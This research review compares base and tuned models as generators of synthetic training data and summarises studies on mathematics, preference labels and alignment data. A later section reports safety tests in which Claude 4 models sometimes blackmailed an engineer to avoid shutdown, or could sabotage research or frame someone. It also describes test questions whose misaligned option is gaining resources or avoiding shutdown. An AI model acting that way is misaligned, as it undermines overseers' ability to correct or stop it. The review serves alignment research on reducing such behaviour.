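On ordinary tasks, students often learn most from data that a base model drafts and a tuned model then corrects. Uncorrected base-model data is less dependable, and when the generators are large, it is usually no better than data from a tuned model. Some researchers think whether the generator is base or tuned matters less than how well its text suits the student.

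### A base model drafts, a tuned model corrects

Zhu and colleagues make the most direct comparison. In their method, BARE (short for "Base-Refine"), a base model drafts each item from three examples and a tuned model corrects it.

One draft was about 45 pupils going on a trip in buses that hold 23. The base model answered one bus, with the other 22 pupils in the school's van. The tuned model specified in the question that the school has no van or other vehicle, and changed the answer to two buses.

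The drafts in the main experiments came from Llama 3.1 70B. The average similarity between 1,000 mathematics problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for its tuned version, even though the tuned model ran at a higher temperature. Rewriting the base model's problems to correct them didn't make them more alike, as their average similarity afterwards was 0.305. The base model's newsgroup messages were also less alike, with an average similarity of about 0.16 against about 0.25 for the tuned model's.

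To see whether this variety was useful, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on 500 GSM8K questions. It got 21.8% of them right before this training, and the table shows its score afterwards.

| Drafts from | Not corrected | Corrected by tuned Llama 70B | Corrected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Llama 70B | 17.8% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
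| Base Llama 70B | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these numbers. Its main text gives 32.8% for base drafts corrected by the tuned Llama 70B, but its detailed results and charts give 29.8%. The 32.8% is the result for drafts written by the smaller 8B base model and corrected by GPT-4o. One appendix table also gives 22.4% instead of 17.8% for the tuned model's uncorrected problems. If 22.4% is right, base and tuned data were equally useful before correction.

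Training on uncorrected problems from either model helped the student little or not at all. When a tuned model corrected the drafts, the student scored 4 to 5 points higher with base drafts than with tuned ones, so BARE's benefit doesn't come only from revising each problem. But switching the corrector from Llama to GPT-4o added 5 to 6 points, so the choice of corrector mattered at least as much as the choice of drafter.

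With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so neither gain from base drafts is conclusive alone, though the two are consistent. The gap between the best synthetic data and human data is clearer. Training on 1,000 problems from GSM8K's human-written training set gave 26.6%, nine points below the best BARE result. Variety probably can't explain that gap, since people wrote those problems. GPT-4o's worked answers may have been easier to learn from.

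### Where base drafts helped less

Zhu and colleagues ran the same comparison on five other tasks. Two are answering questions from supplied documents, one general (HotpotQA) and one medical (PubMedQA). The third is predicting a program's output. For the last two, sorting newsgroup messages and detecting spam, the student was a small classifier trained on 500 examples. The table covers the 70B generators. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for spam detection, which uses F1 scores that account for both missed spam and false alarms.

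| Task | Tuned | Base | Base, corrected by tuned Llama | Base, corrected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17.8 | 22.4 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| Newsgroup sorting | 30 | 29 | 49 | 47 |
| Medical questions | 73 | 73 | 79 | 63 |
| General questions | 55 | 53 | 54 | 56 |
| Program outputs | 26.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| Spam detection | 84.8 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 84.6 |

Without correction, the base model's data was better than the tuned model's only for mathematics. Correction helped greatly with newsgroups, but when Llama corrected the spam examples, the classifier did worse than with data from either model alone. GPT-4o was the best corrector for mathematics and the worst for medical questions. Some of this variation is noise, because each question-answering test had only 100 items. The results are consistent with Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that a model can be good at writing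 data and poor at improving it.

BARE did better with small generators. With Llama 3.1 8B used for both steps, its data beat the tuned 8B model's data on all five tasks where a comparison was possible. On program outputs, the score rose from 20.6% to 28.1%. No comparison was possible on mathematics because the tuned 8B model couldn't produce coherent problems at the temperature used.

The advantage also depends on starting with very few examples. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of starting examples from 3 to 3,000 and put a random three in each prompt. The tuned model's data improved as the collection grew and caught up with BARE's at about 100 examples, a tenth of the size of the generated dataset. A base model's variety can therefore replace a varied set of real examples. A team that already has a few hundred good dilemmas from real users may gain little from base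 drafts, although nobody has checked how many real dilemmas it would need to generate ten thousand.

There is also no evidence that the advantage grows with more data. In a run with 10,000 examples and the 8B models, BARE still came first, by about four points on program outputs and one on medical questions. But every score was lower than with 1,000 examples, possibly because the training schedule changed too. All the students had at most 8 billion parameters, and the generators date from 2024. Today's tuned models write much better problems, but those problems aren't necessarily more varied.

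### Realistic data and useful data

Data can resemble real text closely without training a better student. In *EPSVEC*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic versions of private collections, such as customer reviews, that should match each collection as a whole without revealing any single item. They found that tuned models wrote polished but unrealistic film reviews. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B opened its reviews in far fewer ways than people do, and a language-model judge rated them above real ones for quality. A classifier trained on real reviews could separate the tuned model's positive and negative reviews almost perfectly. It was less accurate on real reviews because people often mix praise with complaint.

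Their method averages the difference between a model's hidden states for real and synthetic texts, adds random noise to protect privacy, and adds the result to the hidden states during generation. They measured realism with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely two collections of text match. For film reviews, the method scored 72.3 with the base model and 8.4 with the tuned one. The base model also scored far higher on business reviews, biology abstracts and peer reviews of research papers.

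Training classifiers on the synthetic texts gave much closer results. On business reviews, accuracy was 83.8% with the base model's data and 75.8% with the tuned model's. On the other three collections, the base model's data was between 0.4 and 2.6 points worse. Crude examples are probably enough to teach a student to tell praise from complaint, but they would be less useful for a student that has to deal with mixed feelings, and ethical dilemmas are closer to that case. If every synthetic dilemma has an obviously right side, the student practices only on easy ones.

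Banayeeanzade and colleagues also show how much a base model depends on the examples in its prompt. With no examples, the base model's film reviews had a MAUVE score of 19.2 and gave a classifier accuracy of 83.2%. Two model-written examples, chosen without reference to real reviews, lowered these to 11.4 and 73.9%. Two that resembled many of the real reviews raised them to 28.6 and 86.3%.

Base models also differ from one another. With two examples and no steering, Olmo 3 7B scored 72.7 for realism on business reviews, while Gemma 3 4B scored 27.0. The Olmo model had seen instructions in midtraining, but this doesn't seem to have prevented it from imitating ordinary reviewers.

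### The cost of filtering

A base model's extra variety is less useful if most of its output has to be discarded. *Think Less, Label Better* (Shi, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025) adapted BARE to questions about faults in telephone networks. A 14-billion-parameter base model drafted questions and answers from technical documents, and an 8-billion-parameter tuned model rewrote them using the relevant passages. A language-model judge then discarded any that were unanswerable, vague or unsupported by the documents.

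| Generator | Pairs generated | Pairs kept | Share kept | Average similarity of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 386 | 13 | 3.4% | 0.35 |
| Tuned | 394 | 303 | 76.9% | 0.65 |
| Base, then tuned | 813 | 273 | 33.6% | 0.47 |

At these rates, 10,000 usable items would take about 13,000 attempts with the tuned model, 30,000 with the two-step method and nearly 300,000 with the base model alone. If variety matters, the two-step method's extra attempts seem reasonable, since machine-written drafts cost little to generate.

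The rates depend heavily on the task. On questions about telecommunications standards, the two-step method kept 49.2% of its output and the tuned model only 26.8%. The judge was the same model that wrote the tuned data and corrected the drafts, so it may have favoured its own style. Shi and colleagues didn't train a student on any of this data, so their results show how variety affects the share of output kept, but not whether it produces a better student.

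### Generators that suit the student

Other research compares generators by how well their text fits the student. The usual measure is the student's average next-token loss on that text. A low loss means the text is close to what the student might have generated.

Interest in fit grew after Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, reported that larger generators often taught small students less well. They collected answers to the same 100,000 instructions from tuned models in several families, then trained five small base models on each set of answers. Gemma 2 9B taught almost all of them better than Gemma 2 27B did, and Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than the 405B version. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma student learned best from its own tuned version. They compare a large model's answers to a university textbook given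 to a primary school pupil, and propose lowering a generator's quality score when the student's loss on its answers is high.

The most surprising result from Xu and colleagues is less convincing. A student trained on GPT-4's answers averaged 5.7 on two chat benchmarks, compared with 14.9 for a student trained on Gemma 2 9B's answers and 16.2 for one trained on Qwen2.5 72B's. GPT-4 also wrote shorter answers, and they suspect that the language models grading the students gave longer answers higher scores. If so, the result reflects the graders' bias toward length more than GPT-4's value as a teacher.

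Newer work uses tests with definite answers. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught new skills to tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They gave a larger model each question with a reference answer, and it rewrote the answer in its own words. They trained on a rewrite only if its final answer was still right.

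When generating data to teach students to use software tools, two Qwen2.5 models preserved the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 98% for the stronger Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The Qwen2.5 models' students still scored higher on average, at 57.9% against 53.3%, although Gemma 4's students slightly outscored those of the smaller Qwen2.5 model. This result does not show that wrong answers are harmless, because the filter had removed them. On science questions, the Qwen2.5 models' students also scored higher, at 65.5% against 63.0%, but there the Qwen2.5 models had also been more accurate on average.

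When the same Qwen2.5 generators answered the questions without seeing the reference answers, their students scored 6 to 9 points lower on average across four tasks. The students gained most when the wording was familiar and the content also came from an outside source.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, make a similar distinction when choosing a teacher for mathematical reasoning. They ask each candidate to explain problems in its own words, without solving them, and measure the student's loss on the first 100 tokens:

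$$R_i=\mathbb{E}_j\bigl[\mathcal{L}^{100}(x_j,\,y_{ij};\,\theta_0)\bigr]$$

Here $x_j$ is a problem, $y_{ij}$ is teacher $i$'s explanation of it, and $\theta_0$ is the student before training. The method picks the teacher with the lowest $R_i$, on the theory that when the phrasing is already familiar, training mostly teaches the student the mathematics.

To check it, they trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct separately on each of six teachers' solutions to the same 1,000 problems. Average accuracy on four tests ranged from 14.5% with GPT-OSS 120B to 43.6% with QwQ-32B, and teachers with a lower loss on the explanations produced better students. Qwen3.6 27B was the second-worst teacher, at 14.7%, so a newer model from the student's own developer can be a poor choice.

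The student's loss on the opening of the actual solutions did not predict which teacher would train the best student. Of the six teachers, Phi-4 Reasoning Plus wrote the solutions with the highest loss but produced the second-best student. Jin and colleagues explain that a solution can be unfamiliar because it contains an idea the student lacks, and that such solutions are the ones worth learning from. This is plausible, but a comparison of six teachers with one student is weak evidence for a general rule.

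Other researchers have also found limits to choosing the most familiar text. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the student's own text was the most predictable to it, but the best results came from letting the student choose among a stronger teacher's continuations. By contrast, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) favours examples on which teacher and student differ most. A team can test candidate teachers with few samples. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) used only 200 from each of six teachers to choose one, and the resulting students did almost as well as those of the best teacher.

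Fit doesn't settle whether to use a base or tuned generator. Xu and colleagues used only tuned generators, and Koh and colleagues compared model families rather than training stages. Ichinose and colleagues compared stages within one family and found that answers from the final Olmo 3 Instruct model trained much better students than answers from its SFT checkpoint. In Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the Llama student did better when GPT-4o, from a different family, corrected the problems. A fair test would match base and tuned generators for fit and then compare their students, but none of these studies did that.

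### From mathematics to values

Koh and colleagues could use a generator that was wrong 17% of the time because they could discard the wrong answers. A team can't discard wrong answers in this way for a dilemma about whether to report a colleague. If the generator always sides with the employer, each answer may look reasonable on its own, but the student will learn to side with the employer too.

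Choosing a generator for its fit could make this worse. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) considers training in which the student writes the text and a teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token. It warns that choosing the most compatible teacher fails if earlier tuning has tilted that teacher towards an undesirable reward, because the student can only imitate the teacher. Similarly, a model that is closely related to the student but flatters its users might well have the lowest loss of any candidate, and that low loss would make its flattery easy for the student to learn.

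Scores on the ordinary tasks also measure average performance, whereas a model's worst behaviour may come in situations that are rare in both the training data and the test. That strengthens the case for variety in alignment data, but scores on school mathematics can't show how much variety helps. Students' behaviour on alignment tests would be better evidence, and a few recent projects have measured it.

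The division of work in BARE probably carries over to alignment data. A base model can supply situations that a tuned model wouldn't produce, and a tuned model can make them usable. But correcting ethical advice requires deciding what good advice is, whereas correcting mathematics problems is mostly a matter of fixing arithmetic and wording. If one assistant answered or corrected ten thousand dilemmas from a base model, the student would be trained on a wide range of situations but only that assistant's judgement.

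## Who should write the prompts, answers and labels in instruction and preference data?

Base models are good candidates for writing prompts and labelling preferences, while tuned models usually write better answers for SFT. For DPO, the student model itself may be the safest source of answers.

Developers began dividing this work between base and tuned models early on. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a short list of written principles in place of human labels for harmfulness. People had written 42,496 requests that might provoke harmful replies, and a pretrained model wrote another 140,335 from a few examples. A model tuned with RLHF to be helpful then answered the requests, criticised its own answers and revised them. In the next stage, a pretrained model judged which of two answers was less harmful.

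### Prompts

*Self-Instruct*, the best-known early method for generating instructions, also used a base model. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks they had written themselves. At each step they showed untuned GPT-3 eight instructions, six of their own and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and let it continue the list. They kept a new instruction only if its wording didn't overlap too much with any existing one. This gave them 52,445 instructions, for which GPT-3 also wrote inputs and answers.

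GPT-3 was a much better source of prompts than of answers. When one of the researchers checked 200 of its examples, the instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the answer was correct in only 58%. When InstructGPT rewrote all the answers, a model trained on the data did 10% better in human ratings.

GPT-3's inputs were also skewed toward one label. For a task like spotting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote sentences without any. Wang and colleagues fixed this by choosing the label first and having GPT-3 write an input to match. A team could do the same with dilemmas by first deciding whether the user ought to report the colleague, then having the base model write a situation where that answer is right. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) extends Self-Instruct by giving the base model a topic for each new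 instruction.

In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) generated far more prompts than they needed and then selected from them. They showed the base version of Llama 3 8B three to five real prompts at a time, drawn from a set of 5,000, and had it write new ones until they had 100 million distinct prompts. Common requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle, were heavily over-represented, so they sorted the prompts into a million clusters by meaning and took one prompt from each of 50,000 clusters for each round of training.

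Students trained on these prompts scored 7.89 on average with a reward model, compared with 7.79 for students trained on a random 50,000. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks with harder questions. The gain was small, but the method takes little extra work once the prompts exist. Base models that copy human frequencies rarely produce unusual dilemmas, and clustering makes these easier to find among the 100 million prompts.

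Tuned models can also write varied prompts when they aren't instructed to write any. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave tuned Llama 3 models only the marker that opens the user's turn. The models wrote a plausible user request, which the researchers sent back to the same model for an answer. They collected 4 million examples this way, without any starting examples.

Xu and colleagues used the tuned Llama 3 8B to make 100,000 examples with Magpie and 100,000 with Self-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, the student trained on Magpie data won 20.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, and the student trained on Self-Instruct data won 7.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's starting tasks, because its prompts mostly kept to the patterns of those tasks. But the two methods also produce answers differently, so the variety of the prompts may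 explain only part of the gap. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues had Qwen2 7B write the answers to Magpie prompts. The resulting student did slightly worse than before but still beat those trained on the other public datasets, which suggests that the prompts were good.

A tuned model produces varied prompts even though its answers are much alike. A likely reason is that tuning mostly trains the assistant's side of the conversation. Developers often leave the user's side out of the loss, so the model's predictions of what users write may have narrowed less.

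These studies don't establish whether base or tuned models write more varied prompts. The evidence for Magpie's coverage is a two-dimensional map of embeddings, where its prompts cover the areas occupied by three older datasets. Yasunaga and colleagues measured only what clustering added to a base model's prompts. A fair test would use the same model to answer prompts from a base model and a tuned one, then compare the students trained on each set.

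For ordinary requests, Magpie is the simpler method. It is less suited to ethical dilemmas, because more than half of its prompts seek information. A system prompt can steer it towards a subject, though a generic system prompt made the generated prompts easier and lowered their quality. A base model that continues a list of real dilemmas produces, from the outset, prompts much closer to the kind needed.

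### Answers

In SFT, the student imitates the answers directly, so there is a strong case for having a tuned model write them. But people can also supply the answers. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used passages from the web as answers and had a lightly tuned model write an instruction that each passage would satisfy. A team could do the same with good replies from advice columns, so that the student doesn't learn one assistant's judgement on every dilemma.

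Yasunaga and colleagues instead drew 200 answers to each prompt from three checkpoints of their own model and kept the one their judge scored highest. Two of the checkpoints had completed only the first round of SFT and gave more varied answers than the latest one. The MT-Bench score was 7.55 with all three checkpoints and 7.53 with the latest alone, a difference too small to mean much. The number of samples mattered more, as the best answer was still improving at 200.

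With preference tuning, the student learns from the contrast between two answers, so it matters how they differ. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, where

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ is how far training has moved the student towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. It starts at zero. A pair's weight in the student's gradient is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, which falls from 0.5 at $m=0$ to 0.007 at $m=5$.

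The student can use any difference between the preferred and rejected answers to raise the margin. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer and the student wrote every rejected one, the student can do this by making GPT-4o's usual phrasing more likely. The pairs then have little further effect on training, even if the student has learned nothing about why one answer was safer. When the student wrote both answers, they share a style, so more of the difference between them is in the content. Training also acts directly on answers the student would give.

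Lambert describes a related problem when a student imitates a teacher's text. The student practises continuing only the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, and an early mistake leaves it continuing text unlike any it practised on. In an older theory of imitation learning, the total error can grow with the square of the text's length, or only in proportion to the length if the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. Lambert treats this as only an analogy for language models because the theory's assumptions don't fit them well.

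In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested where preference pairs should come from. They gave the same kind of SFT to six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They then trained each model with DPO on 10,000 safety-related prompts, changing only the source of the answers. To test the trained models, they sent each one 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate every reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The second column below shows the share of replies rated 5, averaged over the six models. The last column shows a cruder measure, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure.

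| Source of the pairs | Rated most harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer from the original dataset, rejected from the student | 57% | 86% |
| Preferred from a larger open model, rejected from the student | 55% | 85% |
| Preferred from GPT-4o, rejected from the student | 54% | 77% |
| Best and worst from six small models | 28% | 63% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% | 74% |
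| Best and worst from eleven models, including GPT-4o | 22% | 36% |
| Best and worst from the student alone | 14% | 54% |

In the three rows that mention best and worst answers, a reward model chose them, but in the first three rows nothing checked that the preferred answer was safer. The gap between 54% and 14% therefore reflects both where the answers came from and how they were chosen. The fairer comparison is between the student's own answers (14%) and the pool of eleven models (22%). The student's own answers did better for all six students by GPT-4o's ratings, but the pool did as well or better for all six on refusal phrases. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better measure, because a reply can be harmless without containing a stock refusal. Still, the advantage of the student's own answers is less certain than the headline result suggests.

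The evidence that students learn surface cues is fairly good. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell preferred answers from rejected ones nearly perfectly. With the student's own answers, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for preferred and rejected answers overlapped. But Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the cues. The share of harmful replies was 51% originally, 49% after matching the answers for length, 60% after removing stray formatting and 53% after matching them for relevance.

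Average scores on five general benchmarks were nearly the same whatever the source of the pairs, so a team that checked only those benchmarks would have missed a large difference in safety.

Pairs can also be too similar. Wang and colleagues found that students were safest when the pairs were moderately separable. A student's own answers can't teach it something it never writes. If all its samples side with the employer, choosing between them won't teach it to side with the employee. It would first need SFT on good answers from elsewhere.

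### Labels

Calibration matters most for labels, because the reward model is trained to match their confidence. Bai and colleagues showed a pretrained model a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles, such as choosing the reply that a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give. The prompt ended just before the answer. They rescaled the model's probabilities for (A) and (B) to add up to 1 and used the result as the label. If the model gave (A) 0.42 and (B) 0.18, the label was 70% for (A).

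These soft labels gave much better results than hard labels, which record only the winner. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, as they were on a set of test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues also tried having the labeller reason before choosing. They used the RLHF model for this because it reasoned better in writing. Reasoning made large models more accurate at picking the better reply, but the labeller usually ended its reasoning by naming a winner, then gave that option a probability close to 1. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. They therefore clamped the labels, moving any probability outside a set range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more.

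The arithmetic shows why an extreme label does harm. A reward model trained on a label $p$ for the first answer minimises

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

where $\Delta$ is the first answer's lead in reward. The minimum is at $\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.7 asks for a lead of 0.85, while a label of 0.99 asks for 4.60, more than five times as much. Suppose the two answers are equally likely in the reference model and $\beta$ is 1. Reinforcement learning would then ideally give the first answer 70% of the time with the first label and 99% with the second. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the figures are 84% and 99.99%. If 0.7 was the right label, the overconfident labeller has turned a close call into a rule.

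Clamping at 60% limits the lead to 0.41. This prevents the worst exaggeration, but it gives a clear case and a close call the same label whenever the labeller put more than 60% on its choice in both. Averaging over several samples of reasoning would keep the difference. If the labeller picks (A) in seven samples out of ten, the label is 0.7, but this takes ten times as many samples. It also only works if the samples disagree on close calls, and a tuned model may well pick the same answer every time.

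When people disagree about a pair, their combined votes act as a soft label. If 70 of 100 people prefer A in a close pair, the reward model learns a target of 0.7, even though each vote is all or nothing. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of Lambert's chapter, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has the opposite. Averaging over many labels reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

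Probabilities also help when a judge scores answers one at a time. Yasunaga and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 4,000 human ratings to score answers from 0 to 10. Instead of taking the single most likely score, they averaged all eleven, weighted by probability:

$$s=\sum_{k=0}^{10}k\,P(k)$$

If a judge gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 10 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.1, the probability-weighted average score is 9.2. Using this average raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 66.9% to 84.6%. Much of the gain probably comes from separating answers that would otherwise tie at 9.

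### Judges that favour related models

A well-calibrated labeller can still prefer a particular style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that favour student models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two base models on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another.

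If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$, the leakage score for a pair of generators is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right],\qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 24% with Mistral 7B as the student model and 28% with Qwen2.5 14B. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16% and 22%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both. Both pairs with large scores include Gemini, so the bias may depend on how much the two generators' styles differ.

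Li and colleagues looked at GPT-4o and Gemini more closely, using the Mistral students. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the generators' series, and to 2.8% when they came from an older series. So using a judge from the same company as the generator is mainly a problem when the two models are closely related.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased won't help much. In 82% of cases, a small trained classifier could tell which of the three generators a student had learned from. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style or formatting, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on subjective ones, which is a concern for ethical advice.

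Labels carried much less of this bias than answers did. When the generators only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO, the score was 5.2%. This favours having one model write the answers and an unrelated model label them. The team should also test the student with a judge unrelated to either model, because a related judge could score the student's values higher for a familiar style.

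Li and colleagues also tried to correct a judge's bias, using pairs that people had already labelled. They measured how much more often the judge's mistakes favoured a related student than the other model. Warning the judge about the bias or paraphrasing the answers didn't help, and reasoning before the verdict reduced the gap only from 17.8 to 15.6 points. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. To check that such an adjustment works for ethical dilemmas, people would have to decide which answers are better, at least for a sample.

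## What have recent alignment projects learned from their choice of generator?

Recent projects have shown that the choice of generator can greatly change how a student behaves, but they haven't shown whether a base model or a tuned one is better. Anthropic has used both without comparing them on equal terms. Two smaller projects saw large differences when they switched generators, but all the generators they tried were tuned. It is also unclear how far this kind of training carries over to realistic situations, whichever model writes the data.

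### Anthropic's stories and documents

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The test is a "honeypot", a fictional situation that gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In two other honeypots, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the safety training. Most of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AI characters, much of which comes from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

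If that is right, better fiction should help. A base model used the document frame described earlier to write 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on the stories and then on general chat transcripts. That model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained only on the chat transcripts.

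Claude wrote the later documents. It first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then divided each type into subtypes (for example, a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress), several thousand in all, and wrote several documents for each. A fresh copy of Claude revised every document, and a last step scored them against the constitution and removed the weak ones.

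This tree of types and subtypes gets varied documents from a tuned model by varying the instructions. Claude also wrote several documents of the same subtype in one context, which makes repeats less likely. That fits what Jang and colleagues saw in GPT-4o, which varied its answers well within a single reply but hardly at all across separate calls.

The tree did not fully solve the problem. The writing prompt also bans the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily, presumably because Claude kept using them. A student model can inherit such habits. Another instruction asks for documents in a range of tones, including some that criticise the constitution.

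A large set of these documents, emphasizing positive stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the dataset grew to 350 million tokens. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think the variety of formats helped.

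These results don't show which kind of model writes better documents, because the documents also differed in genre and amount. The base model wrote 14 million tokens of fiction, while Claude's documents came in many genres and the full collection was more than twenty times as large.

It is also unclear what makes the stories work. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories in which characters show good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. Misalignment fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked equally well.

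A fair test would give the same titles, lengths and constitution to a base model and its tuned version, then train one student on each set of stories. The base-model prompt already has slots for all three inputs, so the test should be fairly easy to set up.

### The rewrite that did most of the work

Anthropic's experiments with chat data provide more evidence about what a generator has to do well. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of a model behaving well in situations very similar to the honeypots, but this only reduced its rate of misbehaviour in honeypot runs from 22% to 15%. Using the RLHF preference model to select transcripts worked even less well. The researchers suspect that this model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like in such situations.

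They then added a passage about honesty, openness and respect for rules to Claude's system prompt while it generated the answers, and removed the passage before training. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens. The model refuses to misbehave in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it spends more time reasoning about its ethical obligations.

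The difficult-advice dataset did equally well with only 3 million tokens, even though it looks much less like the test, since the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. With the full pipeline described earlier, the misalignment rate was about 1%. Without revising the prompts it was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite of the answers it was 19%, not far below where Sonnet 4 had started, so good dilemmas with reasonable first answers had achieved very little by themselves.

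This is strong evidence for using a tuned model to finish the answers, because base models are poorly suited to this kind of rewriting. It also agrees with BARE, where a tuned model's corrections made base-model drafts useful. Sonnet 4 was both the generator and the student, so the improvement came from a second attempt, made with access to the standard, rather than from a more capable teacher.

The result is weaker evidence about which model should write the dilemmas. Skipping the revision of the prompts tested only whether polishing them matters, and the earlier steps still provided the variety. The guidance for that revision does reflect some of Claude's habits. Too many of its system prompts began with "You are", and the user messages it wrote were long and tidy, with more background than a real person would give. A base model continuing a list of real messages would probably have fewer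 of these habits, but nobody has tried it in this pipeline.

Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 over Opus 4, the larger model in the same family, because Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave in the honeypots. This is a sensible precaution when the student will imitate the answers, but they don't report a dataset written by Opus 4, so they haven't shown that the choice made a difference. A team with ten thousand dilemmas could do the same by running its safety tests on each candidate generator before generating any data.

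### Many documents from small tuned models

Anthropic's document training started from finished models or their base versions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion more in midtraining. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents about AI behaviour, equal to about 1% of the data.

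Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions based on articles and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action would be useful for many goals, since it might let the model gain resources or avoid a shutdown. For the 2,671 questions based on articles, six tuned models (two Olmo 3 models, Nemotron Nano, Apriel, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) wrote documents about AI systems in similar situations. They produced almost 15 million documents, including news stories, lectures and film plots, half showing the aligned choice and half the misaligned one.

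The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents worked about as well on questions that had no matching documents as on those that did, so the model had learned more than a set of answers. Much of the effect remained after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, versus 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in midtraining gave most of the benefit.

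Small, cheap tuned models were evidently good enough to produce this result. Tice and colleagues didn't compare them with one another or with a base model, so we can't tell whether using six helped. Much of the variety must have come from the plan, which had thousands of situations and several document types. With about 2,800 aligned documents for each question, the data must also have been quite repetitive, but the effect was still large.

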